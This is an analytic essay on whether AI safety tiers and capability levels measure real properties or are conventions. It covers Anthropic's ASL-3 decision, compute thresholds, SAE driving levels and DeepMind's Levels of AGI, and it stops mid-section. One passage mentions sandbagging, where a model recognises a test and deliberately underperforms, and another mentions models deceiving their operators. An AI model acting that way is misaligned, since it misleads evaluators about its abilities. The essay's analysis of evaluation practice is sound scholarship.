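# Whether AI capability levels and safety tiers measure real properties or are conventions

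## What AI tiers are and what it would mean for one to track a property

An AI tier, or level, is a named class in an ordered scheme that developers, researchers or regulators use to classify AI systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses numbered AI Safety Levels. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, grades its models' dangerous abilities as "High" or "Critical". Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed levels of general ability, including one called "Expert AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations of training. A model in a higher tier may spend longer in testing, reach fewer customers or run behind filters that block some of its answers.

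People disagree about what the labels stand for. On one view, a tier is like a blood group, which philosophers would call a natural kind because its members share properties for an underlying reason. On another, a tier is a convention, like driving on the left. People follow a convention because they expect others to, and a different rule would have worked about as well.

### Two models at two levels

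In May 2025 Anthropic released two models together, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, at different safety levels. Sonnet 4 had the company's baseline protections, ASL-2. Opus 4 had ASL-3 protections, which added filters that block a narrow range of answers about biological weapons and stricter security against theft of the model. A capability threshold is a described ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. The threshold in this case was the ability to give significant help to people with basic scientific training who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

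One of the tests measured uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. In the models' system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, Anthropic reported that groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had basic internet resources, and other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Anthropic's threat analysis had put acceptable risk at 2.8 times or less and significant additional risk at 5 times or more, so both models were in the acceptable range.

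Anthropic still gave Opus 4 the higher level because it judged the result too close to the threshold to rule ASL-3 out. That caution is easy to defend. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio of almost 2.9, and a three-point shift would be unremarkable with so few participants and a reported spread of 13 points. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the models over three days, also noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in parts of the process. But Anthropic never claimed that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the step as precautionary and leaves open a return to ASL-2 if further tests show that the baseline protections are enough.

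The quantity measured here is a difference in average marks between small groups of people writing plans. The assignment to ASL-3 also rests on the failure of a rule-out argument, which is a case that a model is safely below a threshold. For example, if a model cannot answer textbook questions, it presumably cannot guide an amateur through the laboratory work. The failure of such an argument does not show that the model is above the threshold. Showing that requires what Anthropic calls a rule-in evaluation, which sets a higher bar for success and typically needs trials with human participants.

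Anthropic wrote this asymmetry into its rule. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the higher standard applies if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. A tier with this rule includes both models known to have the ability and models the company has not cleared, and a reader can't tell from the label alone which kind a given model is.

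OpenAI went through both stages with a single model. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. Because of that doubt alone, the company started tightening its security controls and paused internal work that did not meet them. Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a positive finding. In expert-led tests, Astra had discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack.

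### What the schemes sort

Tiers differ in what they are based on. Safety frameworks are the published policies in which developers link capability thresholds to safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sets out the main options for these frameworks in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which distinguishes thresholds of compute, risk and capability.

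Compute thresholds, which lawmakers have favoured, are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites the AI Act, which presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, and US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which set reporting duties at 10^26. A developer can work out the figure without testing the model. But better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of compute, so a threshold can miss a small dangerous model and catch a large harmless one. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using compute as a first filter at most.

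Risk thresholds limit the probability and size of harm, so they would be the most direct guide to what society cares about. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have records of past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little comparable history, so risk thresholds are also the hardest kind to apply.

Most developers have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines these as capabilities, fixed in advance, at which people deem additional safety measures necessary. The paper's practical reason for using them is that evaluators can assess what a model can do more easily than the risk it poses. This leaves out context, such as who can use the model and what defences exist.

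Some labels refer to safeguards, which a company builds rather than discovers and an auditor can check. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes deciding first whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, and then whether, with safeguards in place, the developer can acceptably release it or train it further. The vocabulary often blurs these two decisions. Anthropic's system card applies "ASL-3" both to a set of protections and to the capabilities that call for them. Meta has used "Critical" for the risk a model poses under a proposed form of release, so the same model could be in one tier if it stayed on a company's servers and in another if anyone could download it. OpenAI uses "Critical" to describe what a model can do. Comparing two companies' labels therefore requires first checking that they describe the same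 kind of thing.

### Constructs, proxies and cut points

Anyone with the training records can count operations, but intelligence and skill in biology are constructs, properties that people cannot observe directly and have to infer from test results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, with rulers and scales, because a benchmark measures its object indirectly and no definite metric for that object exists. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure, is therefore important. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses intelligence as its example. A model that does well on an intelligence test with high construct validity is in some sense intelligent, but a high score on a test with low validity may be irrelevant or misleading. The paper reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks.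 According to *The Benchmark Trap*, more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured or none at all, and slightly under half came with no reported case for their validity.

A proxy is a quantity measured in place of the one that matters because it is easier to measure. Compute serves as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Anthropic's uplift trial used a written plan as a proxy for real-world success. Anthropic called such text-based trials substantially weaker proxies because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Ho and Berg, examines the gap between the tests and the threat, starting from the Opus 4 decision.

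OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from late 2026, suggests basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ", which makes "model IQ" the construct and perplexity its proxy. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that laboratories' values are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could then become much better at a dangerous task without its perplexity changing.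 Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code.

Test scores also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training that evaluators use to get a model's best performance. For its biological tests, Anthropic gave its models search and research tools, used versions without the usual refusals when such versions were available, and rewrote prompts after studying failures. A careless tester would have got lower scores from the same models. Low scores therefore support a rule-out argument only to the extent that the tester tried hard to raise them. The Sonnet 4 figure of 1.70 has a similar weakness, because the trial used an earlier snapshot that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final model.

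Finally, someone has to choose the cut points, where one tier ends and the next begins. Anthropic set two for a pair of virology tasks. A score below 50% would rule ASL-3 out, a score above 80% would count as ruling it in, and anything between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%, so it passed the upper line on only one task. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, between the lines on both, and Anthropic cleared it on the evidence as a whole. If the lines had been 65% and 85%, ASL-3 would have been ruled out for Sonnet 4 on both tasks and ruled in for Opus 4 on neither, even though the models' abilities would have been the same.

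### Fever, and four separate questions

Asking whether something is measurable or a convention combines several questions. One person may call fever real and another may call it a convention, and both may be right about different parts of it. Body temperature is a real quantity, and a digital probe and an infrared sensor give much the same reading even though they work on different physical principles. The line at 38 °C is a choice. Some doctors draw it a little lower or higher, the number is round only in Celsius, and nothing special happens in the body between 37.9 and 38.0 °C. What to do above the line is a further choice. A healthy adult at 38 °C can usually rest and drink plenty, while a two-month-old baby with the same reading needs prompt medical attention.

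Four questions pull the parts of an AI tier apart in the same way.

1. Is there a property, and do independent measures of it agree? Psychologists look for convergent validity (tests of the same thing should give similar results) and discriminant validity (tests of different things should come apart), and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to fifty-six AI benchmarks. Agreement is not a given. Anthropic's uplift trial put Opus 4 well ahead of Sonnet 4, yet on 33 questions about biological weapons each model beat the experts on 17, one fewer than an older Claude model had managed. Anthropic put little trust in that question set because human graders scored it unreliably. That may be right, but it leaves fewer independent measures to compare.

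2. Does anything change at the line? Water at 0 °C freezes, so a line there marks a difference in how water behaves. An AI tier would have a boundary of that sort if some ability arrived abruptly, or if a gradual improvement removed the last obstacle to a task. The uplift trial shows how a score can hide this. Every participant made at least one critical failure, including those who had Opus 4, so average marks more than doubled without anyone producing a sound plan. The first plan free of critical failures might mark a real change, and it need not come at 2.8 times or at 5.

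3. Do the duties attached to the tier follow from the property? How much risk is acceptable is partly a question of values, and the Frontier Model Forum says outright that developers cannot settle it alone. Its survey of frameworks in mid-2025 also turned up duties that could change while a model stayed the same. Anthropic and OpenAI each reserved the right to reconsider required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without comparable ones, on condition that they stayed more protective than that competitor. Whatever the merits of such a clause, a rival's conduct is no part of what a model can do.

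4. Would independent assessors assign the same tier? *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this a requirement: thresholds should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree about a given model. Agreement of this kind is valuable, but it is weaker evidence for a property than it looks. Two auditors with the same training records should agree on whether a model passed 10^25 operations, even if nothing of interest happens at that number. Two biosecurity experts may disagree about whether a model gives "significant" help to an amateur, even though the help is real and somebody could in principle measure it.

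## Philosophical accounts of classes, boundaries and conventions

Philosophers have long asked questions like these four about species, chemical elements, psychiatric diagnoses and the rules of the road. Their answers provide standards that an AI tier could meet or fail.

### Classes that support predictions

In the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill pointed out that white things have little in common except being white, whereas scientists keep finding new properties that all sulphur shares. A chemist who has studied one sample of sulphur can predict how the next will melt and burn, but would not learn much about chalk by studying snow.

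In "Natural Kinds", W. V. Quine (1969) asked what makes such predictions work. He took up a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if someone examined it before a certain date and found it green, or if nobody examined it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, yet only "green" gives a sensible prediction about those examined later. Terms like "green" are projectible, meaning that observed cases count as evidence about unobserved ones.

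Quine added that the opposite of a projectible term need not be projectible. A black raven is evidence that all ravens are black, but a green leaf, which is neither black nor a raven, is hardly evidence about non-black things in general. This matters for precautionary designations like the one Anthropic gave Opus 4. "Safely below the threshold" might be a projectible class, if amateurs got stuck at the same steps with every model in it. Its opposite, "not shown to be safely below," mixes dangerous models with models that nobody has tested well, so learning about one member may reveal little about the rest.

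Good classes need not be obvious at first. *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces a passage in which Quine describes how people move from an inborn sense of similarity to standards that come from scientific theory. By the same process, later AI tiers could be better classes than the first ones.

Richard Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argued that many natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters, groups of properties that often occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. For example, members of a species share features of body and behaviour, though not every member has all of them, and interbreeding keeps those features together.

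An AI tier of this sort would contain models that share a group of abilities for a common reason. For example, models that pass a virology test might also tend to be good at fixing failed laboratory procedures, because both tasks draw on the same general reasoning. A developer who had run only the virology test could then predict how well a model would fix those procedures. If a tier doesn't help predict anything beyond the results of the tests used to assign it, it only summarizes those results.

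Even when a tier successfully predicts how models will perform, the prediction might come from the underlying scale. For example, five models might score 60, 70, 78, 82 and 90 on the test that assigns the tier, with the threshold at 80. Evaluators then give them a new task. If their success rates are 30%, 35%, 39%, 41% and 45%, each rate is half the model's score, so the score predicts the results perfectly and the tier adds no information. If the rates are 10%, 11%, 12%, 44% and 46%, the jump at the threshold would be evidence for a class as well as a scale.

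Boyd thought a class needs to fit the world only to the extent that people use it to predict or explain. "Gene" should therefore have few conventional features, while "fish fork" can be largely arbitrary. Being legally married in New York State is a mixture, because the law relies on consent, which is a real psychological matter, and on rules about who counts as properly ordained clergy. AI tiers look most like the marriage case. Whether a model helps amateurs make weapons is a matter of cause and effect. Anthropic's figure of 2.8 times for acceptable uplift is closer to the rule about clergy, although the company derived it from a threat analysis.

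The philosopher Ian Hacking objected that people, rather than nature, decide which properties belong in a cluster. The objection has some force for AI, where abilities may go together only because developers train their models on similar data. A company that removed virology from its training data might produce a strong reasoner that knew little about viruses, and reasoning ability would then no longer predict knowledge of virology. Boyd replied to Hacking that human practices change the world through ordinary causes, so the patterns they produce are as real as any others. That seems right, but patterns that depend on how developers train models last only while developers keep training them that way.

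### Whether made things can form real kinds

Some philosophers deny that artefacts form real kinds. Being artificial does not by itself disqualify a class, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* lists synthetic elements such as rutherfordium among the good candidates for natural kinds. A stronger objection is that a chair or a computer program seems to have no inner nature that settles what it is.

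In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Andrea Ferrario (2025) tested AI systems against "function+", a standard that the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas developed for artefacts. Its criteria are an artefact's function, its operational principle (how the parts work together to perform the function) and its normal configuration (the arrangement that people commonly agree works best). Electric kettles meet the standard easily because they boil water by passing a current through a heating element, and most have much the same layout.

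Ferrario argues that no single operational principle covers AI systems with the same function, such as two spam filters or two sepsis predictors, because what counts as working correctly depends on local demands for accuracy, fairness and transparency. They also have no standard configuration, so as they stand they do not qualify as real kinds. He replaces the missing principle with a "trustworthiness profile", a list of commitments such as keeping accuracy above 90%, and concludes that with this addition the kinds are real.

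The initial failure does not directly apply to tiers. Ferrario asks when two systems count as the same system and when a system remains the same after retraining. Sorting systems into tiers does not require an answer, just as a postal worker can sort parcels by weight without a theory of what makes a repacked parcel the same parcel. Ferrario also treats a trained model as one part of an AI system, whereas the EU's compute threshold applies to the model itself.

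Ferrario's positive theory is more relevant because it includes levels. In a toy example, he gives a system a trustworthiness level of 1 if its accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is at least 70% but below 90%, and 0 otherwise. Systems with 71% and 89% accuracy then share a level, while systems with 89% and 90% do not. Under his rule for persistence, a system that slips from 90% to 89% is no longer the same system, though it would be if the cutoff were 85%. Ferrario says that designers can define the levels so that small changes make no difference. That works in the middle of a level, but in any scheme with separate levels, a small change near a cutoff can move a system to a different level. So people still have to choose the cutoffs, even under a theory that treats kinds of AI system as real.

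### More than one correct classification

In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), the philosopher John Dupré defended "promiscuous realism", the view that the same things can be sorted in many cross-cutting ways, several of which can be correct for different purposes. One of his examples is the lily family, in which botanists traditionally placed onions and garlic alongside tulips. A cook needs to separate all three. The botanists sorted by flower features and ancestry, and the cook sorts by flavour, all of which are real properties.

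On this view, it isn't a problem that the same models rank differently on training compute, hacking ability and help to amateur biologists. A grid operator planning for electricity demand might reasonably sort models by compute, and a bank worried about intrusions might sort them by hacking ability.

Critics say pluralism is too generous, because anyone with a purpose can claim a real kind. But a purpose determines only which question is asked, and the facts determine the answer. A cook who classifies plants by flavour cannot decide what a tulip bulb tastes like. A pluralist can therefore ask those who define a tier to state its purpose and show that knowing which models belong to the tier serves that purpose. Pluralism also does not justify conflicting classifications by two developers with the same purpose. If both claim to identify models that give amateurs significant help with biological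 weapons, but they sort the same models differently, at least one has misjudged a model or they disagree about how much help is significant.

### Convention and the choice between two cut points

A tier could also be useful without predicting anything, because people need to draw the line in the same place. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of such arrangements in *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as arguably still the received view.

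Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people want to fit their actions together and can do so in more than one good way. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, for example, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, they would get a busy signal, and if both waited, the call would not resume. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back. A rule that the older person should call would have worked almost as well.

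His fuller definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, covers a group of people who repeatedly face the same situation. A regularity in their behaviour is a convention if these five conditions hold:

1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
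4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, as long as all or all but one do.
5. There is an incompatible alternative that everyone would have wanted everyone to follow, as long as all or all but one did.

The conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning roughly that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose a score on a shared biology test, either 60% or 80%, at which they will add stronger safeguards. They benefit only if they choose the same score, because one outside assessor can then check both companies and customers can compare their models. The first number in each cell below is A's payoff and the second is B's.

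| | B chooses 60% | B chooses 80% |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 60%** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses 80%** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose both companies have used 80% for years. They conform and expect each other to go on conforming, so conditions 1 and 2 hold. Their payoffs match in every cell, which satisfies condition 3. If either moved alone to 60%, both would drop from 2 to 0, so each wants both to stay, as condition 4 requires. A shared line at 60% would have worked equally well, so condition 5 holds. A convention also requires common knowledge, so the companies would have to publish their lines and each know that the other had read them.

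A convention can be bad for the people who follow it. Suppose the payoff for a shared line at 60% rises from 2 each to 3 each, perhaps because earlier safeguards prevent expensive accidents. Both companies would be better off at 60% than at 80%, but neither would gain by moving alone. If A assigns probability p to B choosing 60%, A's expected payoff is 3p from choosing 60% and 2(1 − p) from choosing 80%, so moving is better only if p is above 0.4. After years at 80%, A might put p at 0.05, which gives an expected 0.15 for moving and 1.9 for staying, so both companies could remain at 80% even if they understood all of this.

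Conventions can also harm outsiders, whose losses do not appear in the payoff table. In one of Lewis's examples, firms keep their prices in line by following a price leader, without an explicit agreement. This suits the firms but may be expensive for their customers. Two developers could similarly settle on a threshold that suits them both but exposes the public to more risk.

The same behaviour can also come from a different game. Suppose each company profits from being laxer than its rival, since safeguards put off some customers. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both set the line at 60%, and 1 if both set it at 80%. If they differ, the company at 80% gets 4 and the one at 60% gets 0. Choosing 80% gives a company a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both choose it, as before. But A would prefer that B alone move to 60%, because A's payoff would rise from 1 to 4, so condition 4 fails. This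 is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and for Lewis the shared line would not be a convention.

The two games differ in how B would respond if A firmly committed to 60%. B would also move to 60% in the coordination game but would stay at 80% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Which game real developers are in depends on their incentives. Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses about less careful competitors would make sense in either game.

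Critics doubt that a convention has to solve a coordination problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Robert Sugden argues that people who play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly can settle into "tit for tat", where each cooperates as long as the other does. If Sugden is right, two developers could keep to a strict line by convention even though each would profit from a single breach. This would require monitoring, because neither developer will respond to a breach it can't see.

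The philosopher Tyler Burge agrees with Lewis that a convention must have an alternative but denies that the people who follow it must know of one. He imagines an isolated society that believes its language is the only possible one, and argues that the language is still conventional. Similarly, a company that believed it had discovered the right threshold might still be following a convention.

A rule backed by legal penalties can still be a convention. Lewis observed that police punish Americans who drive on the left, but Americans would keep to the right anyway to avoid collisions, so the rule remains a convention. A statutory compute threshold would also be a convention if developers valued a common line for its own sake, but it would be an enforced rule if they complied only to avoid fines. A company that would keep its threshold whatever its rivals did is not following a convention either,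 and may be acting on evidence or on principle.

A company's private threshold might still help it coordinate its decisions over time. *Convention for One Thought* extends the idea of convention to behaviour that coordinates a person's past and future selves. Similarly, a developer that fixes a threshold before testing a model makes it harder for later managers, under pressure to release it, to decide that a result over the threshold is acceptable.

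When two lines are both acceptable, people still have to settle on one. Lewis drew on experiments by the economist Thomas Schelling, whose subjects had to coordinate without communicating. They did much better than chance by looking for an option that stood out and that they expected others to notice too. Economists call such an option a focal point. It need not be the best option, and Lewis noted that it could even be uniquely bad. Once people have settled on an option, precedent makes it stand out the next time.

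A visible break in the data makes a cut point easier to agree on. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that armies find it easier to observe a ban on all poison gas than a limit on how much they may use, because "none" stands out and no particular quantity does. If existing models scored 31, 34, 38, 76, 81 and 85 on a test, the gap between 38 and 76 would be an obvious place for a line. A company that chose 50 and one that chose 60 would sort all six models identically, and they would disagree only when someone built a model that scored between the two, such as 55. Round numbers can stand out too. A threshold of 10^25 operations is easy to remember and agree on, but it stands out because people count in tens.

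The philosopher Cailin O'Connor, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that arbitrariness comes in degrees, depending on how likely a given solution was to emerge. On her view almost everything is at least a little conventional, so tiers don't divide simply into conventional and not, as Lewis's definition might suggest. A cut point in a wide gap in the scores would be less arbitrary than one on a smooth curve, because more groups of people would have chosen a point near it.

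### Unknown lines and lines that do not exist

Agreeing on a test is not enough if the threshold uses a vague word, such as "significant" in "significant help". Vague words give rise to an ancient puzzle called the sorites, from the Greek for "heap". To apply it to capability, suppose that evaluators know exactly how many of 1,000 amateurs would succeed at a dangerous task with a given model, and that none would without it.

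1. A model with which no amateurs succeed does not give significant help.
2. If a model with which n amateurs succeed does not give significant help, neither does one with which n + 1 succeed.
3. Therefore a model with which all 1,000 succeed does not give significant help.

The conclusion is absurd, but it follows from applying the middle step a thousand times, and one extra success in a thousand seems too small to matter.

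Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), defends epistemicism, the view that the middle step is false at some exact number. Perhaps significant help begins at exactly 213 successes. The line depends on how people use the word "significant", and slightly different usage would have moved it without anyone noticing. Nobody can know where it is, because even a correct guess would be luck.

Many philosophers find it unbelievable that ordinary usage could pick out 213. Williamson answers that usage can fix a meaning in ways too complicated for anyone to trace. His view also keeps the simple principle that every such statement is either true or false.

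Supervaluationists, following work by Kit Fine in the 1970s, give up that principle. They say that "significant" can be made precise in many acceptable ways, with the line anywhere from, say, 50 to 400 successes. Ten successes are too few wherever the line goes, and 600 are enough. With 213, the answer depends on where the line goes, so it is neither true nor false that the model gives significant help. The middle step of the argument is still false, because every way of making the word precise puts a line somewhere.

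Oddly, this makes "There is an exact line" true, even though no particular number can truly be called the line. Supervaluationists can reply that the sentence means only that any complete decision about the word would have to include an exact line. Another difficulty is that the limits of 50 and 400 also seem vague.

Both views describe a problem that differs from ordinary uncertainty about a model. A larger trial would have narrowed the doubt about Opus 4's uplift ratio, but no trial could settle whether 213 successes in 1,000 are "significant". If two sides would still disagree after seeing perfect test results, they are arguing about the word or about how much risk to accept. A company's statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability does not show whether the company is unsure what the model can do or unsure what counts as having the capability.

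The choice between the two theories makes a limited difference to someone assigning tiers, because a company needs a rule for borderline cases under either one. If Williamson is right, a company that puts a borderline model in the lower tier may be making a mistake that nobody could ever detect, whereas on the supervaluationist theory it is not making a mistake.

Lawmakers often provide such a rule by stipulation. Britain lowered its age of majority from 21 to 18 in 1970 without any sudden change in the judgement of 20-year-olds. Age is precise and easier to check than maturity, which is vague, so everyone knows in advance when they will legally become an adult. However, some sensible 17-year-olds have fewer rights than some reckless 19-year-olds. Anthropic's lines at 50% and 80% on virology tasks work the same way. Once a company has fixed a line, a model's true score is either above or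 below it, and the only remaining doubt is about the measurement. Better tests can reduce that doubt, but the company has not shown that models just above the line are dangerous.

Stipulated boundaries suit regulators better than scientists. Boyd argued that biologists should leave the boundaries between species somewhat indeterminate, because new species evolve through intermediate populations and a sharp line would hide that process. Similarly, researchers who recorded only each model's tier would lose the information needed to see how abilities develop.

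### Classes whose members react

People may change when someone classifies them. Hacking called classes that affect their members in this way interactive kinds, and he called the feedback between a class and its members a looping effect. One of his examples is multiple personality disorder. The diagnosis gave people a new way to understand themselves, and their behaviour changed with it. Drabek (2010) explains that people can know and understand the classifications that social scientists apply to them, whereas a quark is unaffected by being called a quark.

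Developers fit the description well because they read the laws and help write the frameworks. A company planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations could cut it by 18%, to 9 × 10^24, and make up the loss with better algorithms. If several companies did this, the class of models below the EU's line would come to include some as capable as those above it. Lawmakers might then lower the line, and the companies could adjust again.

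Models fit the idea of an interactive kind less well. *Cyborgs* discusses the original idea of a cyborg, a self-aware human attached to a feedback device with no self-awareness. The device belongs to an indifferent kind, whose members do not respond to being classified, and the human to an interactive kind, whose members do. When a developer retrains a model to keep it out of a tier, the two are related in much the same way, since only the developer needs to understand the tier. This might still count as looping in a wider sense, though Allen (2021) argues in *Kinds behaving badly* for keeping human interactive kinds separate from non-human ones. A model would come closer to the human case if it recognised a test, understood what would follow from a high score and deliberately did badly, which evaluators call sandbagging.

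According to Laimann (2020), Hacking claimed that only human kinds are interactive and that interactive human kinds cannot be natural kinds. He also thought that looping makes these kinds too unstable for reliable prediction. Jonathan Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, disagrees and argues that some of the things that researchers in the human sciences classify, those with a biological basis, remain stable.

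Something similar may be true of AI. The amount of help an amateur needs to grow a virus does not depend on how Anthropic words its threshold. A developer can stay below a compute threshold without making its model any safer, and it can get a lower test score by putting less effort into elicitation. But reducing the help amateurs actually get also reduces the danger the threshold is meant to limit. Looping therefore threatens tiers based on proxies more than tiers based on the harm itself, though the harm is much harder to measure.

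## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind modeled their levels of general AI ability on the 0-to-5 scale that engineers and regulators had used for years to describe self-driving cars. They thought the scale had made policy and progress easier to discuss, and they wanted the same for artificial general intelligence. But nobody measures the driving levels, so they work quite differently from the AGI levels.

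### The levels of driving automation

The driving scale comes from SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) classifies a feature by how it divides the work of driving between the car and a person.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over if the feature can't continue | Conditions |
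|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Shared | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2, partial | Car | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3, conditional | Car | Car | Person | Limited |
| 4, high | Car | Car | Car | Limited |
| 5, full | Car | Car | Car | Any that a typical driver could manage |

One car can have features at several levels, such as Level 1 cruise control and Level 4 valet parking.

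With a Level 3 feature for traffic jams, the person behind the wheel must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 feature can bring the car to a safe stop without help, so the person can sleep. SAE rejects fractional levels such as 2.5. A Level 3 feature that handles most failures on its own is still Level 3, because someone has to stay awake to handle the rest.

SAE International states that its driving automation levels are "assigned, rather than measured". A level describes what the manufacturer designed a feature to do, because no set of tests could conclusively verify the feature's level. A feature designed for Level 5 does not automatically drop to Level 4 on a road it can't handle. Similarly, a Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it.

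Manufacturers can still get the level wrong. If a feature occasionally needs a remote operator to take over, it is Level 3 even if the company sells it as Level 4. But outsiders need the company's help to check, because the classification method in the *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* requires the manufacturer's description of proper use. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, US federal policy made manufacturers responsible for determining their own levels, and the regulator would tell them if it disagreed.

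SAE calls its scheme "a convention based upon reasoned agreement", and its history fits that description. SAE adopted most of an earlier scale from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a Level 5. The international carmakers' organisation then aligned its own version with SAE's. The German scale might have worked almost as well, but everyone gained from using the same one. Only the labels and the grouping are conventional, though, since whether a passenger can safely fall asleep depends on the car.

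### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris and colleagues kept the numbers from 0 to 5 but based them on how systems compare with people instead of on the division of work. A system at the 90th percentile on a task outperforms 90% of the comparison group. The scheme combines performance with generality, the range of tasks on which a system performs that well.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
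|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Crowdwork platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
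| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so evaluators would compare a system's English writing only with that of literate, fluent adults. A general system's level is the one it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical tasks aren't required, and the level doesn't depend on how the system does a task or whether anyone has deployed it. "Levels of AGI" rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Competent at writing short essays but weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them Emerging AGI overall.

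"Levels of AGI" calls these placements approximate and acknowledges that unambiguous classification would require a standard benchmark, which it does not propose. Its rating of DALL-E 2, an image generator, shows how loose an estimate could be. The paper rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because it produces better images than most people can draw. But an Expert system has to beat 90% of the adults who have the skill, so DALL-E 2 should be compared with people who can draw well, not with the general population.

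"Levels of AGI" imposes no duties, but it does link levels to risks. It predicts job losses around Expert AGI and the worst dangers, such as systems that deceive their operators, at Exceptional AGI and above. It doesn't explain why deception should become a concern at the 99th percentile rather than the 95th. The paper also warns that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter, since strong chemical engineering without strong ethical reasoning could be dangerous. Two systems at the same level could therefore pose very different risks.

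The same paper also has a scale of autonomy, much closer to SAE's, that describes how people and an AI system divide the work. At Level 0 a person does everything, at Levels 1 to 4 the AI serves as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, and at Level 5 it is fully autonomous. Greater capability makes higher autonomy possible but doesn't require it, so a company could use an Exceptional AGI as a consultant that acts only when someone asks. It would be much easier for an outsider to check how the company uses the system than whether the system beats 99% of skilled adults at most tasks.

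### One system at several levels

Suppose testers give a system 100 tasks. It reaches the 95th percentile of skilled adults on 70 of them and the 30th on the rest, where it still does a little better than anyone who lacks the skill. Its level depends on three choices.

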